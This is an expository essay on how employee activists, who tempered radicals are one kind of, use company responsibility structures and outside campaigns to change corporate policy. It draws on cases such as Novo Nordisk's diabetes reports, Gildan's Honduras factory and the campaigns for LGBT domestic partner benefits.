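# How insider activists use company responsibility structures to amplify outside pressure

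## Who are insider activists, and which company structures do they use?

Insider activists are employees who try to change their employer's policy to advance a cause, such as equal treatment at work or environmental protection. Some do this as part of their jobs, while others do it alongside jobs in accounting, engineering or sales. Researchers have studied them since at least the late 1980s, partly because they know how the company makes decisions and can talk to the people who make them.

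One example is Barbara Waugh, a manager in the research labs of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), who in the late 1990s was planning the company's first conference on environmental sustainability. Eight months into the planning, HP cancelled all conferences to save money. Some of the speakers came from important HP customers, so Waugh renamed the event a "customer visit", removed the posters that called it a conference, and told staff by email and voicemail that anyone could come. In September 1998, 150 people did. *The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) reports that six years later about 500 HP employees belonged to a sustainability network they had organised themselves, and HP gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices. Meyerson credits the meeting with starting these changes. However, the account relies heavily on Waugh's own telling, and corporate interest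 in sustainability was also growing elsewhere, so it is hard to say how much of the change HP would have made anyway.

An outside campaigner, by contrast, is a person or group, such as an environmental or civil rights organisation, that presses a company for change without working there. A responsibility structure often stands between campaigners and management. It is a standing office, committee, council or reporting procedure that a company sets up to handle social, ethical or safety questions. HP's network began less formally, since staff created it without waiting for management. Many companies formally recognise such groups, which then count as responsibility structures.

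The best-known academic term for people like Waugh is "tempered radical". Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, apply it to people who are committed to their organisation and also to a cause, community or ideology that is fundamentally different from its dominant culture, and possibly at odds with it. The term overlaps with "insider activist" without matching it. A sustainability manager whose employer fully shares the manager's goals is no tempered radical, because nothing is at odds. A department manager who takes the Jewish holidays off, against the custom of the office, may well be one, even if changing company policy was never the point. (In the case Meyerson describes, colleagues copied the habit as they rose through the firm, and the company eventually adopted a policy that made religious observance easier.)

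Other sources use the terms inconsistently. The University of Groningen's *Catalyzing Change from Within* (2024) lists activist, advocate, champion, internal reformer and "outsider within" among the labels, while Kump, Heucher and Soderstrom (2025), in *Insider Social Change Agents*, treat "insider activist" as another synonym. A conference paper, *Defining occupational activism in an era of corporate social responsibility* (2026), warns that scholars now apply the idea too loosely to jobs connected with social change. That worry seems fair, because a title such as "head of sustainability" does not by itself show that its holder is pushing the employer to change.

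### Two commitments at once

Meyerson and Scully chose the word "tempered" for its several meanings, which they explain in a later note, *Tempered Radicalism*. Tempered people are moderate, but they also have a temper, an anger that keeps them going. A smith tempers metal by heating and cooling it until it is tougher, and Meyerson and Scully think roughly the same thing happens to people who last in this position.

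The central idea in the 1995 paper is ambivalence, which there means being clearly attached to two things that conflict. *Tempered radicals in manufacturing* (Griffiths, Pio and McGhee, 2022) builds on the paper and stresses that ambivalence differs from compromise. Someone who compromises settles in the middle and may lose what was valuable on either side, whereas the tempered radical keeps both attachments. This makes both sides suspicious. Colleagues find the tempered radical too radical, fellow believers find the same person too conservative, and both groups make charges of hypocrisy. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who recognises the position from experience, adds in a close reading of the paper, *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*, that many tempered radicals feel isolated, and more so as they rise in the organisation.

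This is an uncomfortable way to live, and there are two easy ways to end the discomfort. One can leave, or one can assimilate. Timing makes the choice harder. *Tempered Radicalism* has the example of a woman who wanted her employer to provide child care on site. If she lobbied for it now, she might get a reputation as a strident campaigner and miss promotion; if she waited until she was senior, she would be putting off the thing she cared about, perhaps for years. Assimilation need not involve any decision to give up. Each time a newcomer passes a small test of fitting in, such as laughing along at a sexist joke, the norm behind the test gets a little stronger, and people who have worked hard to become insiders may grow less willing to spend that standing on a cause. (Co-optation, in which a company absorbs critics or their demands without making the change, is a related danger.)

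Meyerson and Scully describe several ways of holding the middle position. The best known is the small win, an idea they take from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who defined it as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". One environmentalist in Meyerson's later research persuaded her company, one step at a time, to put recycling bins under the desks, install a bottle bank in the car park, set computers to shut down automatically and buy fair-trade coffee. Each step was achievable and too minor to provoke resistance, and after a while employees began to talk about conservation and come up with ideas of their own. Before staking their careers on a larger demand, activists can also use small wins to test how much change an organisation will tolerate.

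Glessmer draws two drawbacks of the strategy from the 1995 paper. It is slow, and people who take whatever opening appears are following events more than directing them and can lose sight of the problem they set out to solve. The second drawback is probably more serious for a campaigner outside the company, because the wins that insiders found convenient may have little to do with what the campaigner asked for.

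Alongside small wins, Meyerson and Scully describe local, spontaneous and authentic action, in which people decline to behave as the culture expects. *Tempered Radicalism* gives the example of the only woman among the senior managers of a medical equipment company, who kept being shouted down in meetings. She told the group that they could start listening to each other if they wanted to get some work done, and that otherwise she would not waste her time there. The president thanked her afterwards and promised to run better meetings, and several of the men admitted that they had hated the shouting too.

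This worked partly because she objected in terms her colleagues already accepted, the good use of time. The insiders in these accounts are often skilled at speaking the language of the business. Waugh's "customer visit" is one example. Similarly, an environmentalist at an automotive technology firm told Meyerson that he relies on long-term financial arguments when he pushes for green technology. The 1995 paper also recommends sometimes doing the reverse and using some of the outsiders' language at work, both to make it sound more normal and to find out who responds to it.

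Meyerson and Scully advise insider activists to keep strong ties inside and outside the organisation so that they can speak the language of both. They emphasise support, because outside friends keep the insider from feeling alone and from forgetting why the cause mattered. Insiders can also use these ties more ambitiously, to carry a specific demand from an outside group to management, but the early work covers this much less.

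### What the evidence can support

The 1995 paper draws on interviews, conversations, archival reports and its authors' reflections on their own lives. Meyerson says the early research involved 30 interviews, with people ranging from neurosurgeons and corporate executives to secretaries. Starting in 1995, Meyerson interviewed 182 people in three companies, plus 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents, including nurses, lawyers, investment bankers and a Navy admiral. This larger set of interviews became the basis of a book.

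This many interviews provide good evidence about how such people see their situation and what they try, but weak evidence about how often they succeed. The 56 professionals chose the label for themselves, the cases Meyerson describes at length end well, and the study doesn't compare companies with active insiders to similar companies without them.

Scholars also disagree about whose experience the theory describes. *Tempered Radicalism Revisited* (Bell, Meyerson and colleagues, 2001) brought together Meyerson and Scully, the two white scholars who wrote the original 1995 paper, and Ella Bell and Stella Nkomo, two Black scholars who had collected the life stories of one hundred Black and white women. On a first reading of those stories, the Black women talked about racial and gender injustice at work and acted against it, while the white women were comparatively silent and spoke more about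 their own careers. Bell and Nkomo then asked why a theory by two white women had relied so heavily on the words of Black women. Scully at first thought this unfair, but after counting the quotations in the 1995 paper, she agreed that a disproportionate number came from Black women. The four also noticed that some women aimed their efforts at the company and others at the community outside it, and that a few senior women did both by persuading their employers to give money or staff time to community causes.

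Jones and Squire (2018), in *Disengaging Whiteness and Examining Power in Campus Activism*, go further and call tempering a privilege, because slow, moderate change suits people who have the time and security to wait for it. They argue that when staff of color show their real feelings about racism, others are liable to see them as a threat or as incapable of judgement, so the advice to be authentic carries very different risks for different people. They also object that 37 of the 48 people interviewed for Meyerson's book were white and only four were Black. Meyerson's own total is well above 48, so Jones and Squire may be counting only some of the interviews. Their paper is a conceptual one about universities and offers no new data on companies. But if they are even partly right, management hears mainly from the insiders who can speak most safely, whose priorities may differ from those of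 the people a campaign is meant to help.

Griffiths and colleagues instead criticize earlier studies for covering only managers in information technology and finance, but Meyerson's list includes nurses and secretaries. The 24 interviews Griffiths and colleagues conducted in manufacturing do add people from every level of the hierarchy, including operational staff, about whom there is little earlier research.

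### The structures inside the company

Meyerson argues that people without formal authority need to act together, rather than quietly on their own, to achieve a large change in policy or spending. In Meyerson's account, three things make joint action more likely: an immediate threat or opportunity, a way of describing it that makes acting together seem worthwhile, and an existing structure through which members can organise.

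David Welton (a pseudonym) used a training programme for future leaders at a large Swiss bank to win support for a social audit, a review of the bank's record on social and environmental questions. Some executives already regarded him as a loose cannon, but his fellow members of the programme had unusual access to the top of the bank, and he spent most of a year winning them over. When the group presented the proposal together, the executives approved it and set up a task force with Welton as one of its two leaders. The programme existed to train likely future executives, although Welton's studies under it had included a two-week seminar on social responsibility. It gave the proposal standing with senior management.

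Responsibility structures offer this kind of standing permanently. Companies arrange them differently and their names can mislead, so the table is only a rough guide to common practice in large firms.

| Structure | Who sits on it | What it can decide | Whom it reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee network | Volunteers who share an identity or cause | Its own events and small budget; it can advise on policy | An executive sponsor, or the personnel or diversity office |
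| Diversity council | Managers and staff from several departments, often under a senior executive | Recommendations on hiring, promotion and benefits | The head of personnel or the chief executive |
| Sustainability office | Full-time specialists | Programmes within its budget, reporting methods, draft targets | A senior executive, for example in operations or public affairs |
| Ethics committee | Managers from legal, compliance and technical departments, sometimes with outside experts | Opinions on particular cases or products; in some firms it can block them | The chief lawyer, the chief executive or the board |
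| Board responsibility committee | Company directors, mostly from outside management | Oversight of policy; recommendations to the full board | The full board |

Most of these bodies can put a question on the agenda, gather information and draft a proposal, but few can commit the company to anything costly. An employee network, such as one for LGBT staff, may have many members but no vote on policy. A board committee is close to the final decision, but it meets only occasionally and depends on what managers choose to tell it. So an insider who wants a real change in policy will usually need to work through more than one body, or have an ally among the executives those bodies report to.

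Even seemingly trivial work by these bodies can lead to serious conversations. At one technology company in *Tempered Radicalism*, the diversity committee designed a T-shirt, which fitted in because staff wore T-shirts for every product and event. Colleagues asked one member about hers, which led to serious conversations she would have felt awkward starting. This was a real small win, but the company conceded very little, and counting such wins would be a poor way to measure whether policy had changed.

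### People with the job and people without it

Sustainability offices employ people to work on the cause, whereas networks run on volunteers, and research on the two kinds of insider has mostly grown up separately. Heucher, Alt and colleagues (2024), in *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges*, a review in the *Academy of Management Annals*, tried to bring it together. The sample came to 409 articles, according to the summary by the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*, and the articles fall into five streams of research:

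- employee activism, where staff organise and press their employer openly
- issue selling, or how managers and staff get a problem onto the agenda of top management
- tempered radicalism
- micro-corporate social responsibility, which looks at individual employees' part in a company's social programmes
- social intrapreneurship, where employees build a new product or venture with a social purpose inside an existing firm.

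*Driving change from within* (Alt, 2024), a review, uses the term "insider social change agents" for people who act "either as part of a job title or beyond regular work duties". *No job title required* (Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom, 2026), a later article for managers, gives sustainability manager, director of corporate social responsibility and chief diversity officer as typical titles for those with an official role. The others could hold any job, and the article's examples include a chemist and a marketing vice-president. Drew Wilkinson joined Microsoft as a paralegal and started a staff sustainability community that grew to more than 10,000 members.

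People with an official role have a budget, a reason to be in the meeting and time to do the work. But the employer they are trying to change decides what the job covers and whether it continues to exist, and colleagues may decide that the cause is no longer their responsibility. Volunteers can raise questions that nobody assigned to them, but they do it on top of their normal work and have no authority to implement anything. In practice the two roles can overlap. Wilkinson's community drew on money and support from a Microsoft programme for staff groups, and Welton ended up leading an official task force.

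Both kinds of insider usually have to justify what they want in business terms, and Alt and colleagues think the more ambitious ideas get scaled back in the process. M-PESA, a mobile banking service for people without bank accounts, began as a small social responsibility project. According to one of its developers, the directors had no interest in it. The project survived because the team found funding outside the company.

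According to the review, earlier studies also mostly record wins that are important but confined to one organisation. Alt recommends that researchers study the people who block change as carefully as those who promote it, and draw on knowledge of particular issues from other disciplines, such as the natural sciences. Alt also recommends looking beyond single companies, at what happens when insiders in different organisations and sectors join forces or compete for the same attention and money.

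## How does a demand made outside become company policy?

Campaigners and sympathetic employees each lack something the other has. Briscoe and Gupta, in a 2016 review of research on activism in and around organisations, place activists on a spectrum by how much they know about their target and how much they depend on it for resources. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* explains that employees are at one end, high on both, and independent organisations are at the other. An employee may know which executive decides about suppliers and what that executive worries about, but relies on the company for a salary and could lose it. A campaign group can call a boycott without risking its own staff's jobs, but it may target the wrong department or ask for something the company cannot do.

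Dependence on an employer also affects how insiders behave. Moral anger often drives outside activists to act, but DeCelles, Sonenshein and King found that it does not work the same way for people inside the organisation, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why anger gets in the way of employee activism*. Acting as a group is one partial remedy, and *The Effect of Insider Versus Outsider Activism* (2025) notes that employee activists often work collectively, whereas whistleblowers tend to act alone. In France, some groups of employees register as non-profit organisations within their companies, according to NEOMA Business School's summary of research on how insiders and outsiders divide the work. Registering presumably gives the group some independence, although its members still answer to their employer.

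### From pressure to policy

When outsiders and insiders both push for a demand, it can become policy in roughly six steps. Outsiders make an issue damaging to the company. An insider restates the demand in the company's terms, ties it to a commitment the company has already made, and offers a workable solution. The insider then takes the proposal to a body that can decide on it, and checks whether anyone carries it out. Real cases skip or repeat steps, and several people may share the insider's part. A responsibility structure can help at every step, but measuring how much difference it makes on average requires studies that compare many companies.

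Outside pressure can hurt a company through lost customers, bad publicity or nervous lenders. *Boomerang politics* (den Hond and de Bakker, 2012) examines eight cases of protest over working conditions at suppliers to Nike, Reebok and adidas. When campaigners made too little progress, they escalated by choosing tactics with a larger impact, using more tactics, moving on to suppliers in other countries and targeting other brands. Campaigns can take years to change a company's policy. In 1998 a subsidiary of IHC Caland, a Dutch supplier to the offshore oil industry, won a contract in Burma, then under military rule. Campaigners protested at shareholder meetings and lobbied political parties and some of the company's financiers, but the company accepted a second contract in 1999. A new chief executive finally promised in 2003 to take no more. A responsibility structure adds little to pressure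 of this kind, but it gives the company a place to receive the complaint and someone whose job includes working out how serious it is.

Inside the company, the demand then competes with everything else that managers want from top management. Issue selling, an idea that Dutton and Ashford developed in 1993, is the attempt to win that competition. Success depends on how top managers understand an issue as well as on whether they notice it. Somebody has to make the case for an issue because none is automatically important to a company. A campaigner might say that a factory mistreats its workers, while an insider might present the same facts as a threat to deliveries and to the brand. The responsibility structure helps mainly by giving some employees a mandate to raise such issues. A sustainability manager can bring up the factory as part of the job, whereas an accountant who did so might seem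 to be pursuing a personal cause.

An outside demand is also easier to turn into policy if the company has already promised something similar. Gildan, a Canadian maker of sports clothing, had a code of conduct before it opened factories in Honduras in 1998, so anyone who complained about conditions there could ask it to follow its own code. Such promises are often vague, which helps the insider because management can accept a new reading of them without admitting that it has changed its mind. An office that keeps the records (past pledges, progress reports, minutes of meetings) can quickly find the relevant promise and show how far the company has fallen short of it.

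Managers who accept all this may still not know what to do on Monday morning. The insider therefore needs a draft policy, a cost estimate or a small trial, and this is where a structure's budget and staff time help. (Buchter, who studied insider activists, calls the practical materials they supply "implementation resources".)

Few responsibility structures can approve a proposal themselves, so it still has to reach someone who can. *Moves that matter* (Dutton and colleagues, 2001) analysed 82 accounts of issue selling and found that managers considered it important how they packaged an issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. In *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997), the signs of a good moment that middle managers named most often were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. A formal structure helps with timing and involvement, because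 a committee with a regular place on the executives' agenda can raise an issue without waiting for an invitation.

This research is weaker evidence than a test would be, because it shows only what managers believe works. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* explains that the 2001 accounts came from 42 mid-level managers at one nonprofit hospital. The accounts concerned any issue that might affect the hospital's performance. An issue backed by a hostile campaign is probably harder to sell than most of these, because managers may see the seller as siding with the campaign.

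After a company approves a demand, it still has to carry it out. Outsiders mostly see what the company publishes, whereas an insider with access to internal records can check whether the budget was spent and the factory inspected. But the insider's dependence on executives matters most at this stage, because someone who keeps reporting that an executive has not kept a promise is criticising a person who may control their budget.

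### How a team at Novo Nordisk changed the terms

Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company that makes insulin, provides a detailed example of restating a responsibility. *Shared Responsibility for Societal Problems* (Girschik, 2020) follows a team there that wrote nine reports between 2011 and 2017, called Blueprints for Change, on diabetes care in different countries. Girschik counts the team as internal activists because its members consistently questioned the company's dominant business objectives and wanted it to take on more responsibility for social problems. The study draws on 14 days of observation, recorded meetings, internal emails and the reports. The reports are especially useful because they record what the team thought at the time, before anyone could revise the account.

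The team began with an unthreatening mandate. Top management wanted it to measure, largely for investors, what the company's spending on social responsibility achieved. The first two reports, on China and the United States, did this and presented patients and health services as beneficiaries of the company.

The team's experience in Bangladesh led it to stop describing outside groups as people in need and start describing them as essential partners. Lowering the price of insulin there had not raised the amount sold. Some pharmacies had no reliable refrigerator, doctors missed the symptoms of diabetes, and some patients believed that insulin caused heart attacks. The local subsidiary had made progress by working with a Professor Khan, who had close ties to government officials and set up a training course that doctors paid to attend. In Indonesia, where leading diabetes specialists objected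 to the company's market strategy, team members interviewed doctors, patients and policymakers, listed 63 obstacles to good care, and proposed how each group could help remove them.

Then the team had to persuade its own colleagues. The Indonesian report was a success and other subsidiaries wanted one, but the team had to renegotiate its budget and had less and less time for fieldwork. The team had noticed that top managers put money where they saw the most growth for the least effort. So in the reports on India, Turkey and Russia, it gradually moved from asking which problems were most urgent to asking where the company could have the greatest impact. It also limited the company's responsibility to what suited its expertise and left the rest to partners. This made the idea easier to use for local managers who, one member said, "see that it matters, but not how to do it."

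Girschik compares the business case to a Trojan Horse because it can get activists into business decisions, which they then change from within. The comparison has some merit, since managers came to treat building up a health system as part of doing business. But the new wording also changed the demand. A company that looks for where it can have the greatest impact can pass over an urgent need that it is badly placed to meet, and outside campaigners might care most about that need.

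The team also found that managers could use its language for their own ends. Staff at the Russian subsidiary wanted the report to include a photograph of their general manager with a prominent politician. The team objected fiercely, partly because it did not want the company associated with homophobia. Afterwards, the team put more effort into training. In Japan, it spent a year preparing the report with local managers, trained all the middle managers, and sent material to more than 3,000 staff.

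The formal structure helped the team throughout. The mandate gave the team a reason to visit subsidiaries and question outsiders, and its published reports put the company's commitments on record. Since 2004, Novo Nordisk's bylaws had also included the "triple bottom line", the principle that a business should account for its social and environmental results as well as its financial ones. The team could therefore present its proposals as applying principles the company had already adopted.

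The study is good evidence that insiders can change how managers talk about responsibility, but weaker evidence that they change results. Girschik does not measure whether more patients received treatment, and the subsidiary in Bangladesh had adopted its approach before the team arrived. The process also did not start with a hostile campaign. Girschik calls the case exceptional and suggests that companies with a weaker record may need strong outside pressure before internal activists can make progress.

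### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers helps to show how outside pressure and inside work combine. Suppose a firm compares the cost of conceding (C) with the harm it expects if it refuses, which is the chance that the campaign hurts it (p) times the size of the harm (H). It concedes if:

C < p × H

Suppose conceding costs the firm 10, the chance of harm is 0.2 and the harm would be 40. The expected harm is 8, less than the cost of conceding, so the firm refuses. The campaigners would have to raise the chance above 0.25 or the harm above 50 to win on their own.

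Now an insider runs a pilot in one department and finds a way to cut the cost of the change to 7. Because 7 is less than 8, the firm concedes, even though the campaign is no stronger than before.

However, the insider might also help management prepare its defence, for example by explaining which accusations the campaigners are likely to make next. If this halves the chance of harm to 0.1, the expected harm falls to 4 and the firm refuses again, despite the cheaper solution. The campaigners would now need to threaten harm of more than 70. The insider may help the defence unintentionally. If they write a memo on how badly a campaign could hurt the company, hoping to persuade executives to concede, the executives can also use it to work out what they need to defend.

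The model assumes that conceding ends the campaign, which is often untrue. In the earlier example, with a cost of 7 and a 0.2 chance of harm, suppose a 0.05 chance of the same harm remains after the firm concedes. Conceding then costs 7 plus an expected harm of 2, and the firm refuses because this total of 9 exceeds the expected harm of 8 from refusing. A credible assurance that the campaigners would stop could therefore be worth as much as the pilot. Managers don't have numbers like these, and some will want to do the right thing regardless, but they do ask whether a concession will end the pressure. Often neither side trusts the other enough to settle this directly.

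### Brokers

A broker passes information, demands or offers between two parties that have little direct contact. Gould and Fernandez (1989) made the idea precise by dividing a network's members into groups that do not overlap, then looking at cases where something passes from one person to another through a third. The three people can fall into groups in five ways, each of which gives the person in the middle a different role.

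For company campaigns, the most relevant is the gatekeeper, who receives something from an outsider and passes it to a member of the gatekeeper's own group. An employee who brings a campaigner's demand to management does this. LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, a textbook chapter, adds that gatekeepers control outsiders' access to the group, so an employee in this position can also keep a demand out. A representative works in the opposite direction and carries something from their own group to an outsider, as when a sustainability manager tells campaigners what the company is prepared to offer. A liaison belongs to neither side, like an independent mediator who meets the company and the campaigners separately. (In the remaining two roles, the people at either end belong to the same group. The person in the middle is a coordinator if they belong to it too, and a consultant if they do not.)

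Insider activists fit this scheme awkwardly because it puts each person in only one group. An employee who carries a campaign's demand to the chief executive is a gatekeeper for the company if grouped by employer, but a representative of the campaign if grouped by cause. Management and the campaigners may group this employee differently, which helps explain why both sides are suspicious of tempered radicals.

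The grouping also affects what a broker does well. Writing about how research evidence reaches potential users, the William T. Grant Foundation argues that representatives are well placed to advocate because they share the goals of the people they speak for and have direct contact with the audience, while liaisons are freer to specialise in translating between the two sides. If the same holds in companies, an insider who believes in the cause should be good at pressing a demand but less good at convincing management that the campaigners will stop once they have won. Management may find a liaison more believable on that point.

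### When management blocks the way

The demand can also start with insiders whose own managers won't listen. Keck and Sikkink described a political version of this in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* explains that in their "boomerang" theory, local activists whose government blocks them turn to international organisations. These organisations persuade foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever is in the way, so the demand returns to the country with more force.

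Den Hond and de Bakker apply the theory to companies, and Gildan is their clearest case. Workers at its factory in El Progreso, Honduras, could not resolve their complaints with local management. They turned to a Honduran group that defended women's rights in export factories, and through it reached the Maquila Solidarity Network, a campaign group in Canada, where Gildan was based. In January 2002 a Canadian television programme reported that the factory ran 11-hour shifts, required pregnancy tests before hiring, and fired employees who tried to form a union.

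Gildan dismissed the allegations. It then adopted an industry certification scheme, sought accreditation from an auditing company, and later endorsed the standard of the Fair Labor Association (FLA), which many people thought stricter than the industry's. Meanwhile, the campaigners won the support of Amnesty International, Oxfam and an investment fund that held Gildan shares. The company closed the factory and finally opened another, promising to give the former workers preference in hiring. The campaigners accepted a settlement under the FLA's supervision, although they had wanted a tougher standard.

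The workers got further this way than they had with their managers, but their factory closed before the two sides settled. They also lost some control over the argument. Den Hond and de Bakker observe that once both sides appealed to outside standards, attention shifted from conditions in the factory to whether each certification scheme was legitimate.

Even with strong allies, the boomerang sometimes fails. In *The Corporate Boomerang*, McAteer and Pulver (2009) compared two campaigns over oil in the Ecuadorian Amazon, both of which relied heavily on activist shareholders. The campaign to stop Burlington Resources from drilling did better than the one to make Chevron clean up earlier damage, which they attribute to how cohesive the networks were and how vulnerable the companies were. That is plausible, but with only two cases it's hard to rule out the simpler explanation that companies give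 up a future project more readily than they pay for a past one.

Outsiders can also start the process. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes campaigns in which international organisations meet an obstacle and then bring in local activists, and it examines how legitimate such campaigns are. People tend to assume that a boomerang campaign represents those affected, because they asked for help. That assumption is less safe when outsiders sought the activists' help, and a company that discovers this can easily dismiss the insiders as recruits.

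## What did employees seeking LGBT workplace rights do, and what did they win?

The best-documented case of insiders changing company policy is the effort by lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) employees to win equal treatment at work. In the United States in the 1990s, one of their main demands was domestic partner benefits, which would give an employee's unmarried partner the same benefits as a husband or wife. Health insurance mattered most, because most working Americans get it through an employer and same-sex couples could not marry. Campaigners also asked for smaller benefits, such as leave after a partner's death.

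### Pressure from employee networks

Raeburn (2004), in *Working It Out*, found that no major American company insured the partners of gay and lesbian employees in 1990. By early 2004, over 200 of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), or about 40%, did so. Most companies that adopted the benefit did so only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees had pressed for it.

In a study of the Fortune 1000, Raeburn surveyed 94 companies, interviewed 69 gay employee networks and 10 executives, and wrote three case studies. Only some of the surveyed companies had a network, so Raeburn could compare companies with and without one, which Meyerson's interviews with tempered radicals did not allow.

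The executives tended to play down or ignore the employees' part, despite evidence to the contrary, and to say that the benefit made business sense. Roberts (1997), a reporter for Minnesota Public Radio, heard a similar explanation from the diversity officer of the insurer St. Paul Companies, who said the company wanted to improve productivity and attract customers and staff "from all walks of life". At Northern States Power, the state's largest utility, a financial consultant named Kerry Severson had lobbied for the benefit and was surprised when the company introduced it. So even the people who press for a change may not know why management agreed. Raeburn's mix of sources offers some protection against giving insiders too little credit, as a researcher who asked only executives probably would, or too much, as one who asked only insiders might.

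Raeburn explains the movement's rise by building on an older idea, that political movements grow and win when politics opens up to them, for example through a new law or a sympathetic government. A movement that targets companies also depends on conditions outside politics, so Raeburn looks for "institutional opportunities" in the wider social and political situation, the broader gay and lesbian movement, the media, and the workplace.

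Minnesota in the 1990s is a rough example. A state law banned discrimination against gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. A local campaign organisation, the Gay and Lesbian Community Action Council, helped employees organise, and companies were competing for skilled staff. Scott Fearing, who worked for the council, told Roberts that the law made more people willing to be open at work and gave them the confidence to ask for the benefit. The law therefore helped partly by encouraging employees to become activists within their companies, and also by making employers check whether their benefits were fair.

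A framework this broad is hard to disprove, because anyone looking back at a success can usually find a favourable condition in at least one of the four areas. But Raeburn also uses it to explain an apparent decline in new organising at companies after 1995, which is a harder test than explaining growth alone.

The finding about employee pressure is probably best supported for the companies that offered the benefit early. Githens (2012), in *Organization Change and Social Organizing Strategies*, reports two formal LGBT networks in the Fortune 1000 in 1980, 69 in 1998 and 220 in 2012. Unless the number of networks grew far faster between 1998 and 2004 than afterwards, dozens of the roughly 200 companies offering the benefit in 2004 had no formal network. Informal groups may have pressed some of these companies. Others may have copied their competitors, in which case insiders at the early companies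 influenced the later ones indirectly.

### How campaigns in Minneapolis and St Paul helped each other

Some insiders deliberately influenced other employers. In *Inhabited Ecosystems*, DeJordy, Scully and colleagues (2020) studied campaigns for domestic partner benefits in the mid-1990s at 24 organisations in Minneapolis and St Paul, Minnesota. According to the online magazine Impakter, they interviewed 72 people, including members of 24 workplace groups and the directors of the two organisations that connected the groups. At its largest, the groups' alliance included 27 workplace groups and a local LGBT rights nonprofit.

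The alliance began with two co-workers who decided to form a group. They contacted a former colleague who had moved to another employer. At her request, her new boss sponsored a public forum about LGBT issues at work. People who met there set up a small task force, which grew into the alliance. Members shared tactics and model documents and kept the ones that worked, with no central body deciding strategy.

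Many of the activists worked in accounting, information systems, marketing or operations and had never run a campaign. Early workshops taught them how to start a group and find allies in senior management. The alliance set up a speakers' bureau and shared an organising manual written by one employee. The nonprofit in the alliance provided a meeting place and advice on advocacy, the companies provided money and respectability, and staff at the public university brought experience as activists.

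Employees could also cite progress at one company when arguing for change at another, especially in the same industry. By 1997, Roberts reported, all of Minnesota's major insurers except Blue Cross Blue Shield offered the benefit to their own staff. But Fearing, who organised a statewide network of gay and lesbian employee groups called the Workplace Alliance, said that one employer knew its competitors offered the benefit and still had not discussed it until an employee asked the personnel department about it. As an organiser, Fearing had a reason to stress the employee's role, but the story is plausible because managers can know about a policy elsewhere for years without anyone having a reason to raise it.

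A few companies in the alliance adopted the benefit quickly, but most did not. DeJordy and colleagues identify five things that kept the activists going during the long wait:

- They learned even from attempts that management had blocked.
- They borrowed from each other's approaches, some of which were more radical than others.
- They helped each other avoid stagnation.
- They built solidarity and skills across the whole set of organisations.
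- Together, they widened the range of issues the movement worked on.

A failed attempt at one company could help activists at others. It showed what managers objected to, so a group elsewhere could prepare an answer before its first meeting. The activists who had failed were also still available to help. Those who felt stuck took ideas and encouragement from people at other employers, while those who had won stayed involved because they saw others struggling. In a campaign confined to one company, activists would have had fewer people to learn from and less reason to continue after winning.

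Opposition sometimes left a group stronger. Senior activists could reach top management easily, but groups that met resistance had to build a larger and more varied set of allies, and Impakter reports that this helped them keep going in the long term. One chief executive said that employees would get the benefit "over my dead body", but the organisation adopted it after he retired. The activists were lucky that he retired, but a group that had dissolved after his refusal would have been poorly placed to take advantage.

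When the benefit stalled, many groups also turned to a broader range of LGBT issues at work, which gave members something they could achieve in the meantime. *Inhabited Ecosystems*, a short summary from the University of Rhode Island, now recommends doing this deliberately, by treating setbacks as invitations to rethink the group's focus, tactics and partners. The risk is that a group can keep choosing easier goals and call each change a rethink. In the Twin Cities, the company groups that had already won probably reduced this risk, since they were a constant reminder that the original demand was achievable.

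The study gives good evidence of how activists kept a long campaign alive, but weaker evidence of how many companies would have adopted the benefit without the alliance, because all 24 organisations were in one metropolitan area and under the same state law. Around 2000, only 11 states had laws protecting gay workers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Booming Economy Encourages More Gay Friendly Companies*, so employees in most of the country were organising under worse conditions. More recent work suggests that ties between employers matter for other causes too. Stöber and Girschik (2024) argue in *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* that communities of activists from different organisations build momentum and affect how determined their members are to seek change from within.

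The University of Illinois had a similar arrangement under one employer. Githens interviewed 21 people about an effort there that started in the 1980s, and read the 318 messages that activists on its three campuses had sent to a shared mailing list. Progress came from a structured activist group at some stages and from a loose coalition at others. To varying degrees, the activists both presented themselves as a minority asking for equal treatment and joined with others to ask for benefits for all unmarried couples. The broader demand brings in more allies, but the employer would have to cover more people.

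### Free programmes for vague promises

Activists in France faced a different problem, because many employers there had already adopted diversity policies in the 2000s. Many of these policies expressed a commitment to "gender, disability, age …", and LGBT activists argued that employers did nothing for the groups the list left unnamed.

Starting in the mid-2000s, the activists filled the gap themselves. They wrote content that companies could use immediately, designed model programmes for including LGBT employees, and gave it all away. These implementation resources work because vague policies don't tell managers what to do. A personnel manager whose employer has announced a commitment to diversity needs something to show for it, but may have no budget for LGBT issues and know little about them. A free programme meets that need, and it lets the activists who wrote it decide much of what the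 policy means in practice.

The offer puts pressure on the company whichever way it responds. If managers accept the programme, the activists get the change they wanted, or at least a start. If managers refuse, they can no longer say that they lack the money, time or expertise, because someone has offered them all three. Activists used such refusals to denounce companies' commitments as superficial. Sometimes the company agreed but its employees reacted with hostility, for instance to material against homophobia. The activists could cite this as evidence that the company had a problem and needed to do more.

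The usual advice on issue selling is to arrive with a solution, because that makes a proposal easier to accept. Here, offering a solution also made refusal more embarrassing. The tactic depends on an employer that has made a public promise, however vague, and cares whether people think the promise is sincere. A company that had never mentioned diversity could decline the free programme with little embarrassment. The tactic may also work less well for other causes covered by the same policies, such as campaigns against racism.

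When activists provide free materials, they do work that the company arguably should have paid for. Depending on what the activists do next, an employer may also accept an awareness programme in place of a more demanding change, such as disciplining managers who discriminate.

In *Militer de l'intérieur*, Buchter (2023) studies five LGBT networks inside large French companies and public administrations, using interviews and archives that cover several years. Buchter finds that the networks could demand more as they became better known and more legitimate inside the organisation, and that they criticised their employers more and more forcefully for failing to act against discrimination.

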